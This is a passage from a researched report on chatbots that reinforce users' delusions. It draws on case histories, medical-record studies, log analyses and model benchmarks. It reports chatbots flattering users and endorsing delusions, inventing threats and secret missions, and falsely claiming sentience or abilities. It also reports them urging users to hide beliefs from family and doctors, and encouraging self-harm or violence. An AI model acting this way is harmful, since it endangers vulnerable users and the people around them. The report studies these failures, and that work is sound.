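| Show random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Show examples that contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Show examples that fit the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instructions about which examples to show | 5.9% | +5.4 |

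A chatbot with no instruction to agree had much the same effect as one told to confirm every guess. People became slightly more confident, and hardly any found the rule. In another group, the researchers told the chatbot to make people feel clever and correct, and 11.8% found the rule, more than with the default chatbot. The choice of examples may therefore matter more than the flattery. The puzzle took a median of about five minutes and nothing depended on the answer, so it can't show how people behave when they are frightened or in love.

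A larger experiment suggests the opposite. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave 1,500 people a range of tasks, such as investing money or forecasting the stock market. Participants said which way they were leaning, and some then talked to a chatbot before deciding, while others decided without one. The chatbot was sycophantic, offering 63% more arguments for the person's initial leaning than against it. Yet it brought people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together. Of 249 researchers who predicted the result, 82.3% had expected the gap to widen.

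Making the chatbot even more sycophantic weakened this effect but didn't leave people further apart than they were without a chatbot. Conlon and Schwardmann think users expect some flattery and allow for it, much as people do with a salesman. Participants who used AI at least weekly moved closer together than the others did, which counts against the idea that familiarity alone makes people too trusting.

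The two results are compatible. Conlon and Schwardmann's chatbot gave useful information, and people converged more when it stated more facts and more opposing arguments. In the number puzzle, the chatbot's badly chosen examples were the only new evidence. A user asking about a car outside is in a worse position than either group, because the chatbot has no relevant facts to offer. Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment is good evidence that sycophantic advice doesn't make most people's everyday decisions more extreme, but it has much less bearing on weeks of conversation about secret surveillance.

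### Can a delusion belong to two parties?

All of these accounts treat the belief as something in the user's head that the chatbot influences from outside. Lucy Osler, a philosopher at the University of Exeter, argues in *Hallucinating with AI* (2025) that a delusion can be spread across the person and the machine.

The argument starts with a thought experiment by the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers. A man called Otto has Alzheimer's disease and keeps addresses in a notebook that he always carries. He looks up a museum as readily as another person would remember where it is, so Clark and Chalmers count the notebook as part of his memory. Osler replaces the notebook with a chatbot that remembers past conversations. If the chatbot adds an invented museum to the list of Otto's favourite places, the error becomes part of how he remembers. Osler regards this as a matter of degree. Remembering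 is shared more fully between the person and the tool when the person trusts the tool, uses it constantly and has adapted it to their own needs.

People rely on one another to check what is real. Someone who hears a faint ringing may ask a partner whether they hear it too. A chatbot also talks back, and Osler thinks it can seem to offer this kind of agreement while taking the user's own account as its starting point.

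Her main example is Jaswant Singh Chail, who believed he was a Sith assassin, a kind of villain from *Star Wars*. In December 2021 he discussed a plan to kill Queen Elizabeth II with Sarai, his chatbot companion on the app Replika. Sarai called the plan "very wise" and told him he was well trained. On Christmas Day he entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow. Doctors later found that he had psychosis.

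Psychiatrists have long observed that people with delusions often don't act on them. Osler speculates that Sarai's agreement helped turn Chail's private belief into action by making it feel shared. Hourican and Gavalas also acted on their beliefs. But the people who act are the ones who reach the courts and newspapers, so these cases can't show that chatbots make action more likely.

One objection is that something can cause and sustain a belief without being part of it, just as a king's vanity is his own even though a flatterer may sustain it for years. In an interview with the National Academy of Medicine, Ragy Girgis, a psychiatrist at Columbia University, treats the user as the only believer. He places every unusual idea on a scale of conviction from 1% to 100% and thinks that a chatbot increases people's conviction, perhaps from 20% to 30%. Hamilton Morrin, a psychiatrist at King's College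 London, similarly describes "a sort of echo chamber for one" in Scientific American's *Truth, Romance and the Divine*.

The case of Taka, the Japanese neurologist, supports the objection. His delusions continued after he stopped using ChatGPT, and his manic behaviour got worse. If ChatGPT had been an essential part of the delusion, removing it should have made more difference. Osler could reply that a belief may form between two parties and later survive in one of them. That is possible, but the distributed account would then explain little about the delusion after the conversation ends.

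Osler's account is stronger on where the content comes from. An echo only returns what someone has said, whereas ChatGPT gave Small new details, including 87 past lives and a bookshop. Small told NPR that ChatGPT reflected what she wanted to hear but was "also expanding upon" it. Osler accepts that readers can reject the theory of distributed minds and still agree that false beliefs can develop through a long exchange as well as from a single wrong answer. The case records support this weaker claim well.

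### How the belief ended

Hourican began to recover weeks after he went out with the hammer, when he read news reports about people who had had similar experiences with AI. His belief slowly faded. James was still trying to rescue ChatGPT when he came across a New York Times article about Brooks. He told NPR that a few paragraphs in, he thought, "Oh my God, this is what happened to me."

Such stories are unusually good evidence because they weaken all the earlier confirmations at once. If ChatGPT also gave a stranger a secret mission that was false, it would probably say such things to James whether or not they were true, so each message is weaker evidence that its claims are true. A friend who disputes one claim at a time can't do this as easily, because the chatbot can answer each objection with another false claim.

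Brooks began to doubt when the authorities he had warned didn't reply. He then took ChatGPT's claims to Gemini, which told him that they weren't possible. When he confronted ChatGPT, it said that none of it was real. A second chatbot starts without the weeks of messages that built up the story, so its answer is more independent than another reply in the same conversation. But Gemini apparently didn't reject the claims at once, and a few months later it was telling Gavalas about a robot at Miami airport. Using a separate conversation probably helped Brooks more than the choice of chatbot did.

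Small stopped believing only after a second failed meeting. She wrote to ChatGPT that it had done this more than once, and it replied, "I led you there twice." This time she went through the transcripts to see how the story had developed. She then learned from press reports that other people had been through something similar. She had once worked as a crisis line counsellor, but her training in helping people in distress hadn't protected her. She still uses chatbots, but forces them back into what she calls "assistant mode" when she feels drawn in.

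Brooks, James and Small now help moderate online support groups. Brooks and James's group, the Human Line, grew out of a Reddit chat and has around 200 members, including relatives of people who are still caught up in a delusion. Members talk in text channels and on weekly audio calls. James values the disagreement and the slower replies because ChatGPT had been "such a frictionless environment". The calls can be painful for relatives when someone who has only recently come out of a delusion still speaks of a chatbot with reverence. The moderators say the group doesn't replace professional care.

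These accounts come from a handful of people who recovered and were willing to speak to journalists, and their memories of what changed their minds may be wrong. Time, sleep or using the chatbot less could have helped as much as the article or the second opinion. People who still hold the belief rarely join a group for those who have given it up. One of the Human Line's founders, known as Dex, hoped the group would help him reconnect with his wife, who had told him that she was communicating with spirits through ChatGPT. He has given up that hope, and the marriage has ended.

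The medical literature has little more evidence. *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) is a peer-reviewed report of a single case, and it describes the wider evidence as anecdotal media reports.

### What clinicians advise

Therapists may not learn that a patient uses a chatbot unless they ask. An article in JAMA Psychiatry urges them to raise the subject, according to InsideHook's *Therapists Should Ask Patients About Their AI Use, New Paper Advises*. Shaddy Saba of New York University, who co-wrote it, recommends asking without judgement, as a therapist would about alcohol or drugs. That seems sensible given how ashamed Brooks felt afterwards.

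The American Psychological Association (APA) recommends that users check any medical or mental-health information from AI with a health professional, limit use that interferes with sleep, work or social life, and ask the chatbot to challenge their thinking. The last suggestion may help someone who is still unsure, but a chatbot that argues against the user on request is still doing what the user wants. Brooks's many requests for a reality check didn't break his belief.

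Girgis advises families and clinicians to watch for long hours with a chatbot and for trouble at work, at school or in relationships. If they see these signs, he says, they should first ask the person to use the chatbot less or remove it altogether, before the belief becomes fixed. A clinician can add other treatment as needed. Girgis bases this urgency on the strong claim that a delusion held with 100% conviction is irreversible, although medication can often control it.

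The claim is hard to test on these cases. Hourican and Brooks both recovered, which by Girgis's account means they never reached 100% conviction, but nobody measured it at the time. The claim also seems too pessimistic as a general rule. The DSM-5 includes brief psychotic disorder, in which a person can have delusions and return fully to normal within a month. The advice to act early still makes sense even if later recovery is possible.

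Removing the chatbot may not be enough, since Taka became violent after he had stopped using ChatGPT. Someone whose family persuades them to stop may still need a doctor urgently.

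## Who is harmed, and why are these errors worse than other errors?

A chatbot's false claim is more dangerous when it confirms what a frightened user already fears and gives him a reason to act. A man told that people are coming to kill him may go outside with a hammer, as Hourican did, while a student given the wrong year for a battle may lose a mark. The model may produce both errors in the same way.

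### What a false confirmation adds

In psychosis, ordinary thoughts and events can feel unusually important, and according to one theory, delusions begin as attempts to explain that feeling. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) applies this theory to a man in his thirties in England who believed that his brain had been rewired and perfected. ChatGPT told him he might be "at the frontier of human consciousness", which gave him an explanation for a feeling he already had. An error such as a wrong date would rarely explain a strong feeling in this way.

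Unlike a vague fear, a specific false claim can also give a person someone to confront or somewhere to go. Gemini directed Gavalas to a storage centre, ChatGPT gave Small a beach and a time, and Ani told Hourican to act now. A deadline is particularly harmful because it leaves less time to sleep or ask someone else.

The user's false beliefs may come to include the people who could correct them. Gemini allegedly told Gavalas that his father was a foreign agent. In simulated conversations run by Nicholls and his team, it told the user to hide his delusions from his family and psychiatrist, the Pulitzer Center reports. Shah and Morrin's patient refused the antipsychotic olanzapine in the emergency department and said ChatGPT's advice had influenced him. He might have refused it anyway, since he refused the same drug weeks later in a private unit. But he also recalls ignoring all advice from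 his family, friends and doctors during the episode.

Other people can be hurt without seeing the conversation. Soelberg killed his mother, whom ChatGPT had allegedly linked to surveillance through a printer. A driver who stopped near the Doral storage centre would not have known why a man with knives was waiting there. Companies are also at risk, because a user who believes that a real company is following him can easily find its address.

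A user's delusions can also weaken a chatbot's usual safety response. *Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues, 2026) tested chatbots with 30 invented users, based on 40 real case reports and played by a language model. Each user had two versions, one in distress and one in the same distress with a delusion added. The chatbots recognised the distress about equally often in both, but some were up to 4.5 times less likely to direct the deluded user to help. A user who described self-harm as a spiritual act could therefore get approval, when the same disclosure without the delusion would have led to a crisis referral. The problem was severe in the smaller open models, which anyone can download, and nearly absent in GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5.

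Ordinary bad advice can still be very dangerous. Pierre and colleagues mention a patient who became psychotic after taking sodium bromide at a chatbot's suggestion. Doctors could identify the chemical and have the patient stop taking it, but a man who believes that his doctors are part of a plot is harder to treat.

### How the danger depends on the belief

According to Au Yeung and colleagues, most delusions in the reported cases are grandiose, although some are persecutory. Common themes include the beliefs that the user has a spiritual mission, that the AI is conscious or godlike, and that it returns the user's love.

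To someone with a persecutory belief, violence can seem like self-defence. This endangers anyone the chatbot names, or whoever happens to be outside at the time. Relatives who deny the plot can look like part of it.

A romantic attachment makes the user want to be with the supposed partner, so the main danger is usually to the user. Wongbandue died after a fall on the way to meet a woman who did not exist. Gavalas came to see death as the way to join his AI wife. A failed meeting may not end the attachment, since someone in love has a reason to accept the chatbot's excuse and try again. The user may also start to treat a real partner as an obstacle.

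A grandiose belief often feels wonderful, so the person has little reason to seek help. "At the time, I believed I was thinking more clearly than ever," Shah and Morrin's patient wrote afterwards. He was confident about leaving his job for a music career. ChatGPT advised him to get enough sleep, to hold back an unedited two-hour recording of his thoughts and not to quit without a plan, but it also suggested ways to brand and promote his revelations. The likely harms of such beliefs are lost jobs, money and reputation, and delayed treatment. They can also lead to contact with the police. A Danish man in his twenties, convinced that he could protect Europe from American tariffs by predicting the stock market, spent two days wandering the grounds of parliament until the security service asked him to leave.

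People with **cognitive impairment** can be harmed without having a delusion. Wongbandue asked sensible questions about whether Big sis Billie was real, and the chatbot answered falsely. A person with memory problems may also forget a warning from an on-screen notice or a daughter. Psychiatric Times (2025) lists older adults and young people among the groups at risk, but we can learn little about someone like Wongbandue from research on psychosis, because he would probably not appear in a study of patients with psychotic disorders.

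One person can hold several of these beliefs. Gavalas's romance was the reason for his missions, and the supposed federal agents made them seem urgent.

### Why 414 cases don't give a rate

The Human Line Project, the support group that Brisson founded, has the largest public collection of cases. It had 376 self-reported cases when The Observer investigated in April 2026, and 414 cases in 31 countries in May, according to the BBC investigation on Hiru News. These cases involve all the leading chatbot companies.

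The total is very weak evidence of how common the problem is. It includes people only if they, or someone close to them, connect what happened with a chatbot, hear of the group and get in touch. The 414 reports would imply about 4,100 cases if one in ten is reported, or about 414,000 if one in a thousand is. Nobody knows which figure is closer, and the total can rise because of a newspaper article as well as because more people are being harmed.

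The Danish man's case shows how easily a case can go uncounted. Hospital staff heard about ChatGPT when he was admitted but did not pursue it. About six months after leaving hospital, he read an article in a Danish newspaper that had looked for people with delusions linked to AI and reported that it couldn't find any. He contacted the journalist.

Some people in these cases, including Brooks and Hourican, report no earlier mental illness. This is important, but it is a weaker reason to blame the chatbot than it might seem, because anyone having a first psychotic episode has had no psychosis before, whether or not they used a chatbot. These psychiatric histories are also hard to check. *Characterizing the spiral*, a 2026 review of possible mechanisms, notes that they often come from the users themselves or the press, and that most reported cases include no structured psychiatric assessment.

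People with "no history of psychosis" may still have other psychiatric diagnoses or a history of drug use. Jim, a 51-year-old sign-maker in the west of England, had never been psychotic or manic before he spent hours a day talking to Grok. His doctors now believe that extended chatbot use brought on his psychotic episode. But he told The Observer that he had started smoking cannabis at 13, had briefly been addicted to heroin in his twenties, and had diagnoses of ADHD and post-traumatic stress disorder. A questionnaire could accurately record him as having a history of mental illness or as having no history of psychosis, depending on what it asked.

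### What doctors' notes can add

Studies of medical records avoid some of these problems because patients don't have to volunteer. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, a psychiatrist at Aarhus University, and two colleagues searched the notes of 53,974 patients who used psychiatric services in the Central Denmark Region between September 2022 and June 2025. They looked for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and common misspellings, and found 181 notes about 126 patients.

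Two of the researchers judged that chatbot use might have harmed 38 of these patients. Eleven had delusions, six had suicidal thoughts or harmed themselves, and five had eating disorders. The rest had problems such as mania, obsessions or anxiety. Chatbots also seemed to help 32 patients, who used them for things like learning about their illness or easing loneliness.

The count of 38 cases could be too low or too high. Staff didn't routinely ask about chatbots, and the search would have missed a note that mentioned only Gemini or Grok. In Aarhus University's *New research*, Østergaard calls the cases "the tip of the iceberg", but says greater awareness among staff probably explains part of the rise over time. The count could be too high because the researchers included cases in which a chatbot had only potentially contributed. A patient whose delusion was about a chatbot could qualify even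 if no chatbot had encouraged it.

A later American study separated those possibilities. In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) searched the records of 215,712 people who had received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. They found 73 patients with a diagnosed psychotic disorder whose notes mentioned AI, and sorted them by the role AI had played.

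| | Chatbot use made psychosis worse | Neutral chatbot use | Delusion about AI, no recorded chatbot use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 28 | 17 | 28 |
| Median age | 27.5 | 29 | 36.5 |
| In a first psychotic episode | 61% | 18% | 29% |
| Earlier psychiatric hospital stay | 57% | 82% | 79% |
| History of psychiatric medication | 89% | 94% | 86% |

The most interesting result is the gap between the harmed patients and the neutral users in the share who were in a first psychotic episode. The two groups were about the same age, so that doesn't readily explain it. Bergson and colleagues think people may be especially vulnerable early in a psychotic illness. Alternatively, doctors may ask newly psychotic patients more about recent changes in their lives, and so hear more about chatbots.

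A first episode doesn't mean the patient was previously healthy. Of the 28 harmed patients, 17 were in a first episode and 25 had a history of psychiatric medication, so at least 14 were in both groups, although the records may count drugs that doctors started during the episode. The researchers judged that chatbots had worsened existing symptoms in 18 patients and had brought on symptoms in only three previously healthy people.

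The 28 patients are 0.013% of everyone in the search, or about one in 7,700. Bergson and colleagues say this agrees with OpenAI's estimate of how many ChatGPT users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, but that estimate is about five times higher and covers all users in a week. The Vanderbilt figure is better understood as the share of mental health patients whose doctors diagnosed psychosis and happened to record a harmful conversation with a chatbot.

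### Does the chatbot cause the illness?

There are three main views about cause, and each could be right about different people.

| View | What would have happened without the chatbot | What a good study should find |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots produce delusions in healthy people | The person would have stayed well | Heavy use begins before any symptoms, and heavy users fall ill more often than similar light users |
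| Chatbots worsen or shape an illness already under way | The person would still have fallen ill, but later, less severely or with different beliefs | Early symptoms come first, then worsen faster in heavy users |
| Ill people use chatbots more | The illness would have been much the same | Early symptoms come first and use then rises, but cutting use makes no difference |

The Danish man's case is among those that best support the view that chatbots can make healthy people ill. He had no personal or family history of mental illness, took no drugs, and had friends, a close family and a girlfriend. He uploaded about 200 pages of his diary to ChatGPT and asked for a psychological assessment. Over about four weeks of intense conversation, he came to believe that he belonged to a secret resistance movement. ChatGPT kept confirming this belief and urged him to hide his thoughts from people who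 did not understand him.

His psychiatrist, who later read the full log, agrees with him that he would not have become ill without ChatGPT. They may be right, but he was also finishing a master's thesis while both his parents and another close relative were seriously ill. A first manic episode in a man's twenties is also not unusual. Nobody can observe what would have happened if he had not used ChatGPT.

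Pierre and colleagues concluded from their patient's chat logs that ChatGPT had helped form her delusion that she could talk to her dead brother, and wasn't just the subject of it. At first it warned her that it couldn't replace her brother. After she pressed it and encouraged it to use "magical realism energy", it told her that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging. Her technical knowledge didn't protect her, though she was a medical professional who had worked with language models.

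She recovered in hospital, but the delusion returned three months later. By then ChatGPT had moved her to GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate". Pierre and colleagues say the second episode arose largely without encouragement from the chatbot, and they accept that this supports a more coincidental role for it. The first episode may have left her with a belief that could return on its own, or her illness may have been able to produce the belief without the chatbot.

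Another plausible explanation is that ill people simply use chatbots more. Someone who is manic at four in the morning wants to talk, and a chatbot is always available. But this can't account for everything in the logs, because it ignores the chatbot's replies, which can make an illness more dangerous even if they didn't cause it. Shah and Morrin think drugs more likely caused their patient's illness, but the transcript shows ChatGPT discouraging the medicine his doctors had prescribed.

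The best-known account of how these cases develop is a paper that Morrin, Tom Pollak and other researchers published in The Lancet Psychiatry in March 2026. According to the Pulitzer Center's summary of the paper, users start with practical questions, come to trust the chatbot, move on to personal or philosophical subjects, and enter a loop of validation. This pattern fits the cases of Brooks, Small and the Danish man well, but it is based only on reported cases of harm, so it can't show which step is risky.

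Current evidence best supports the view that chatbots worsen or shape an illness that also has other causes. This evidence comes from the logs and the Vanderbilt classifications, which two researchers made from doctors' notes using categories that nobody has clinically validated. The Danish case gives reason to suspect that a chatbot can sometimes start the illness. *Characterizing the spiral* concludes that no reported case has established a causal relationship.

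### Sleep, drugs, grief and isolation

Sleep loss is the hardest of the other possible causes to separate from the chatbot. It can help bring on mania, but it is also a symptom of mania, and long conversations at night can cause it. Pierre and colleagues' patient had gone 36 hours without proper sleep while on call before the conversations about her brother, so ChatGPT didn't cause that sleep loss, but she then spent another night awake talking to it. Shah and Morrin's patient slept about five hours in six nights. Jim stopped sleeping as his relationship with Grok deepened. But the Danish man's smartwatch recorded about eight hours a night for most of the period, which suggests that these episodes can happen without severe sleep loss.

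Researchers who compare only people who slept equally badly will miss any harm that chatbots do by keeping people awake, but if they ignore sleep, they may blame chatbots for the effects of insomnia. They need to know whether the chatbot use or the sleep loss came first each night. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, a 2026 paper on chatbot safety, says that disrupted sleep, compulsive use and withdrawal from people may all appear before a user becomes markedly unstable.

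Drugs are a stronger explanation in some cases than in others. Shah and Morrin's patient had drunk alcohol and taken psilocybin, ketamine and cocaine at one event, and his symptoms soon followed. Pierre and colleagues' patient had stopped her antipsychotic, restarted her prescribed stimulant, lost sleep while travelling and gone back to ChatGPT before she relapsed, so it is unclear which of these mattered most. Amandeep Jutla, a neuropsychiatrist at Columbia University who was not involved in her care, thought the chatbot was unlikely to be the only cause, according to Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma*.

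Bereavement probably explains what people believe better than when they become ill. Her brother had died three years earlier, and Shah and Morrin's patient had lost a parent a few years before his episode. A loss that old doesn't explain a sudden illness well, but it can make someone badly want a particular story to be true.

As with sleep loss, it is hard to tell cause from effect with isolation. Withdrawing from people may cause psychosis, be an early sign of it or result from spending all day with a chatbot. Isolation isn't necessary for the delusion to develop, either. A partner and a friend brought Shah and Morrin's patient to hospital, and relatives brought in the Danish man. Living with others may not prevent the delusion, but it makes someone much more likely to notice it.

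### Which study could separate these views?

Researchers would need to start with people who have no psychotic symptoms and follow them over time. With their consent, researchers could collect dated chat logs and sleep records, and ask regularly about drugs, stress, social contact and unusual beliefs. They could then see whether heavy chatbot use came before the first symptoms, and whether heavy users fared worse than light users who had started with similar risks.

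Such a study would have to be very large. At the rate recorded at Vanderbilt, 10,000 mental health patients would include only one or two known cases. Recruiting people at higher risk, such as those with a recent mood disorder, would make the study more practical, but researchers would learn less about healthy users.

Even good timing data could mislead, since a person may start using a chatbot more because of a change in their mental state too slight for a questionnaire to detect. A randomised trial would be more convincing. Nobody could ethically assign people to a chatbot that reinforces their delusions, but doctors could offer some recovering patients help with using chatbots less and compare their relapses with those of patients receiving usual care. If the first group relapsed less often, chatbot use would be a likely contributor to relapse, though the trial couldn't show that chatbots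 make healthy people ill.

Pollak regards the short period when GPT-4o was most sycophantic as the clearest evidence that companies can influence what users believe. Hospitals could also check whether admissions for new delusions rose during that period and fell afterwards. A real effect might be hard to find because the period was so short and records of chatbot use are so incomplete.

Published research on these harms is still limited. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, from August 2026, found seven articles on AI psychosis. Six were conceptual, and the other tested how models responded to simulated users. The Danish and Vanderbilt studies did count real patients, but both looked back at notes that doctors had written for other purposes. In October 2026, Bergson and colleagues still listed prospective studies with chat logs among the work to be done.

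## How often do models do this, in real logs and in tests?

Researchers have looked for these behaviours in the chat logs of people who came to harm and in test conversations, usually with an invented user. They have good evidence that models often agree with delusions and that some models do this far more than others. They know much less about how often a chatbot invents a threat or claims to have checked something when it hasn't, because most studies don't count those separately.

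### Logs from 19 people

Moore and colleagues studied chat logs from 19 participants, with 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. They found the participants through a survey, word of mouth and the Human Line Project. They left out logs that showed no sign of delusions, so the results describe delusional conversations but don't measure how common they are. About 81% of the chats were with GPT-4o and 12% with GPT-5.

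One person supplied 31% of all the messages, while the shortest log had only 125. The researchers calculated a rate for each participant and averaged those rates to keep the longest logs from dominating the result.

The researchers drew up 28 labels for things that users and chatbots wrote. Labelling every message by hand would have taken too long, so they had Gemini 3 Flash read each message, along with the three before it, and score from 0 to 10 how well the message fitted each label. Most labels needed a score of at least seven to count as a match, but labels about harm and a few others needed at least nine.

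Three people graded each of 560 messages to test Gemini's labelling. Gemini agreed with their majority verdict 77.9% of the time. Its kappa against that majority was 0.57, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The people scored 0.61 among themselves on a similar measure, so some labels are hard for anyone to apply. Gemini's mistakes were mostly false alarms. In the randomly chosen half of the sample, Gemini found 49 matches and the people found 25, so many of the published rates are probably too high.

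The last column of this table shows how many of Gemini's matches the people upheld.

| What the message does | Average share of messages | Matches upheld |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot praises or encourages the user | 65.0% | 15 of 18 |
| Chatbot treats the user or their ideas as historic or cosmic | 37.5% | 4 of 13 |
| Chatbot misrepresents its abilities | 36.7% | 5 of 14 |
| Chatbot restates what the user wrote | 36.3% | 3 of 9 |
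| Chatbot endorses a delusion | 29.4% | 9 of 12 |
| Chatbot claims or implies that it is sentient | 21.2% | 13 of 14 |
| User expresses a delusion | 15.5% of user messages | 8 of 12 |

The figure for sentience is among the most reliable. The overall figure for sycophancy is less reliable. The paper gives it as more than 80% of chatbot messages in the text but more than 70% in a chart caption, and the category includes restating what the user wrote, which good listeners also do.

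Chatbots endorsed delusions in a larger share of their messages than users did, which suggests that they were not just echoing users. But chatbots' messages tend to be longer, which gives a labeller more chances to find an endorsement in each one.

The label for misrepresented abilities comes closest to a count of false checks. All 19 people received at least five messages with this label. If human reviewers upheld 5 in every 14 matches throughout the logs, the rate would fall from 36.7% to about 13%, though 14 messages are too few for a firm estimate. The paper gives two kappa values for Gemini's use of this label, 0.08 and 0.25, and both indicate poor agreement.

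The label excludes invented web searches and includes a lot of bodily role-play, so even a perfect count under it would not be a count of false checks. The codebook's example of a match is a chatbot describing sex with the user as if it had a body. Two of the three graders rejected a message in which a chatbot wrote that it could feel the user's feet on the ground, but the researchers later thought it probably should have counted.

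None of the 28 labels is specifically for invented threats, although the logs contain at least one such threat. A user who had come to believe that the chatbot was sentient showed it articles and other people's accounts that argued otherwise. The chatbot dismissed them and persuaded the user that discovering "something they have worked very hard to suppress" had put the user in danger. Such a message could be labeled as dismissing evidence or endorsing a delusion. Three of the 19 people felt that someone was watching them, but the study doesn't count how often a chatbot told them so.

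Conversations continued longest after seven kinds of message, including those that misrepresented a chatbot's abilities. After a message expressing romantic interest, conversations ran more than twice as long as after other messages at the same stage, and after a chatbot's claim of sentience they ran more than 50% longer. These claims may keep people talking, but absorbed users may also prompt more of them and stay longer anyway.

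Two of the researchers checked by hand every user message that Gemini had flagged for suicidal or violent thoughts. They upheld 69 of 81 and 82 of 133. After suicidal messages, the chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of cases, and encouraged or assisted self-harm in 9.9%. After violent messages, it encouraged the user in 33.3% of cases and discouraged violence in 16.7%. (One passage of the paper gives 17% for encouragement, apparently by mistake.)

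The rates for violence are alarming, but the evidence for them is weak. Only Gemini labelled the chatbot's replies, and in the test sample people agreed with just three of the ten it labelled as encouraging violence and three of the ten it labelled as discouraging it. Some replies clearly encouraged violence, though. One user wanted to kill people at an AI company that he believed had killed his AI girlfriend. The chatbot suggested that he try to resurrect her first and then, if he still wanted to "burn them", do it with her beside him.

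### What does OpenAI's 0.07% measure?

Calculating a rate for the general public would require ordinary users' conversations, which the companies hold. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or about 560,000 out of 800 million, showed "possible signs of mental health emergencies related to psychosis or mania". The company has since said that its estimates "come with uncertainty" and may change significantly, according to the investigation that the Pulitzer Center republished.

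OpenAI has not disclosed how it defines or detects these signs. A member of its council on wellbeing told The Observer that even the council's members don't know how OpenAI arrived at the figure.

The method is especially important because the figure is so small, about one user in 1,430. A detector that wrongly flagged one healthy user in 1,430 would produce the whole 560,000 even if nobody were ill, and one that missed half of the ill users would make the problem look half its true size. When Moore's team checked Gemini's flags for violent thoughts, 38% were wrong, even with the strict cut-off. OpenAI's detector may be much better, but outsiders can't check it.

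The estimate also describes users, not ChatGPT's replies. The 560,000 could include someone in a manic episode who asked for a recipe and got a good one, and someone who asked whether the neighbours were spies and was told to see a doctor. The figure therefore can't show how often ChatGPT confirmed a delusion, let alone caused one. It also can't show how many people are affected over a year, because it is weekly, and the same people or different people might show these signs each week.

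### Early tests with a scripted user

Test conversations avoid some of these problems, because researchers can test several models on the same fictional user. *The Psychogenic Machine* (Au Yeung, Dalmasso and colleagues, 2025), an early benchmark study, tested eight models on 16 conversations with 12 user messages each. A clinician wrote the cases, in which each user starts out lonely, curious or anxious, becomes increasingly deluded, and finally wants help with something harmful, such as cutting off other people or spending ruinous amounts of money.

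In one version of each story, the user states the delusion and the harmful plan openly, and in the other, the user hides them behind requests that sound reasonable.

GPT-4o mini scored each reply 0 if it challenged the delusion, 1 if it carried on without confirming or denying the delusion, and 2 if it agreed with the delusion or elaborated on it. The average over all eight models was 0.91.

| Model | Average delusion score (0 is safest) | Replies suggesting help, out of 6 |
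|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.26 | 4.56 |
| GPT-5 | 0.42 | 3.75 |
| o4-mini | 0.81 | 2.62 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.88 | 1.75 |
| GPT-4o | 1.08 | 1.75 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 1.26 | 1.44 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.26 | 1.19 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.34 | 0.69 |

In 51 of the 128 conversations, the model never suggested professional or social support. Models did worse when the user hid the delusion, which is worrying because a user like Brooks, who asks for help with an email to a government agency, may sound reasonable.

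Results also depended on the kind of delusion. Models were most likely to confirm grandiose beliefs. They were less likely to confirm referential beliefs, in which ordinary events seem to carry a special meaning for the user. But they suggested help for referential beliefs in an average of only 0.69 of six possible replies, compared with 3.16 for romantic delusions. Soelberg's suspicion of a blinking printer is close to a referential belief, so this low rate may be a gap in the models' safeguards. The evidence is limited, though, because it comes from four of the 16 scripts.

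The clinician wrote the user's lines in advance, so even a very good reply couldn't calm the user down. The fixed script makes the comparison fair, but it doesn't show how a real conversation would have gone. All eight models are also now old.

### Agreeing with Lee, or adding to his story

Nicholls and his colleagues graded by hand how five newer models answered Lee, their invented user. Grok 4.1 Fast, GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Pro were consistently dangerous. They confirmed Lee's delusions, sometimes elaborated on them, and advised him how to act on them. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 were consistently safe, and improved with a longer conversation history.

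This study is more useful than most for judging fabricated claims because Nicholls distinguishes a model that agrees with a delusional message from one that adds to it. He told The Observer that GPT-4o would agree with such a message, while Grok would respond "yes, and…". For example, Grok added the nail and the psalm that it prescribed for the haunted mirror.

The team usually collected only one reply to each message, but it repeated one of the worst cases. When Lee brought up suicide, Grok described death as a kind of liberation and encouraged him, and it did much the same in four out of five runs. That result is unlikely to be due to chance, at least for that message.

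Google updated Gemini after the tests, and the new version seems safer to Nicholls. A Google spokesperson said the company couldn't fully assess the findings because it hadn't seen the conversations. xAI didn't reply to The Observer.

### The same model in an app and through an API

Most researchers test models through an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send messages directly to the model. Ordinary users type into an app or website, where the company may add its own instructions, filters and memory. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, tested whether models behave differently in the two settings.

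The test began with 14 opening messages about conspiracies, pseudoscience and experiences typical of psychosis or mania. Each opening was used in four conversations, with GPT-4o and GPT-5 each tested once on the ChatGPT website and once through the API. Another model, Kimi K2, played the user for 20 turns in each conversation. Research assistants copied every message to and from the website by hand. The test produced 56 conversations and 1,120 replies.

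Two assistants graded each reply for four good behaviours, such as pushing back or referring the user to help, and four bad ones, such as sycophancy or reinforcing a delusion. They rated the strength of each instance from 1 to 3. Their grades for particular behaviours correlated only moderately (0.41), but the main results were the same with either grader.

GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much bad behaviour through the API as on the website. It also referred users to help 40 times as often on the website. GPT-5 behaved somewhat worse on the website, though the difference was smaller. Researchers therefore can't apply the same correction to API results for every model.

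On the website, GPT-4o showed three times as much bad behaviour per reply as GPT-5. But GPT-5 still averaged nearly one instance of sycophancy per reply and was more often sycophantic than critical.

GPT-4o and GPT-5 referred users to help about equally often, but at different times. GPT-4o's referrals peaked at the fourth turn and then declined, while GPT-5's became more frequent until near the end of the conversation. An average over the whole conversation would not show this difference, but GPT-5's pattern is much better for someone whose condition is getting worse.

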